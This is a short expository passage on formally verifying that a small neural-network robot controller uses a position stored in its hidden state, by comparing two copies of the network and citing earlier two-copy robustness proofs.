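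Proving that the robot also uses the decoded position would require comparing two copies of the controller that receive the same sensor readings. One copy's hidden state would be shifted by the amount that represents one metre east, and the verifier would have to prove that this shift always makes a homing robot turn further west. In 2017, Katz and colleagues used two copies of a network to prove that small changes to any input have only small effects, but they succeeded only with small networks. The competition's file format, introduced in 2026, can express claims that involve several runs of the same network. A controller with a few dozen units would be a good place to try proving such a claim about a stored position.
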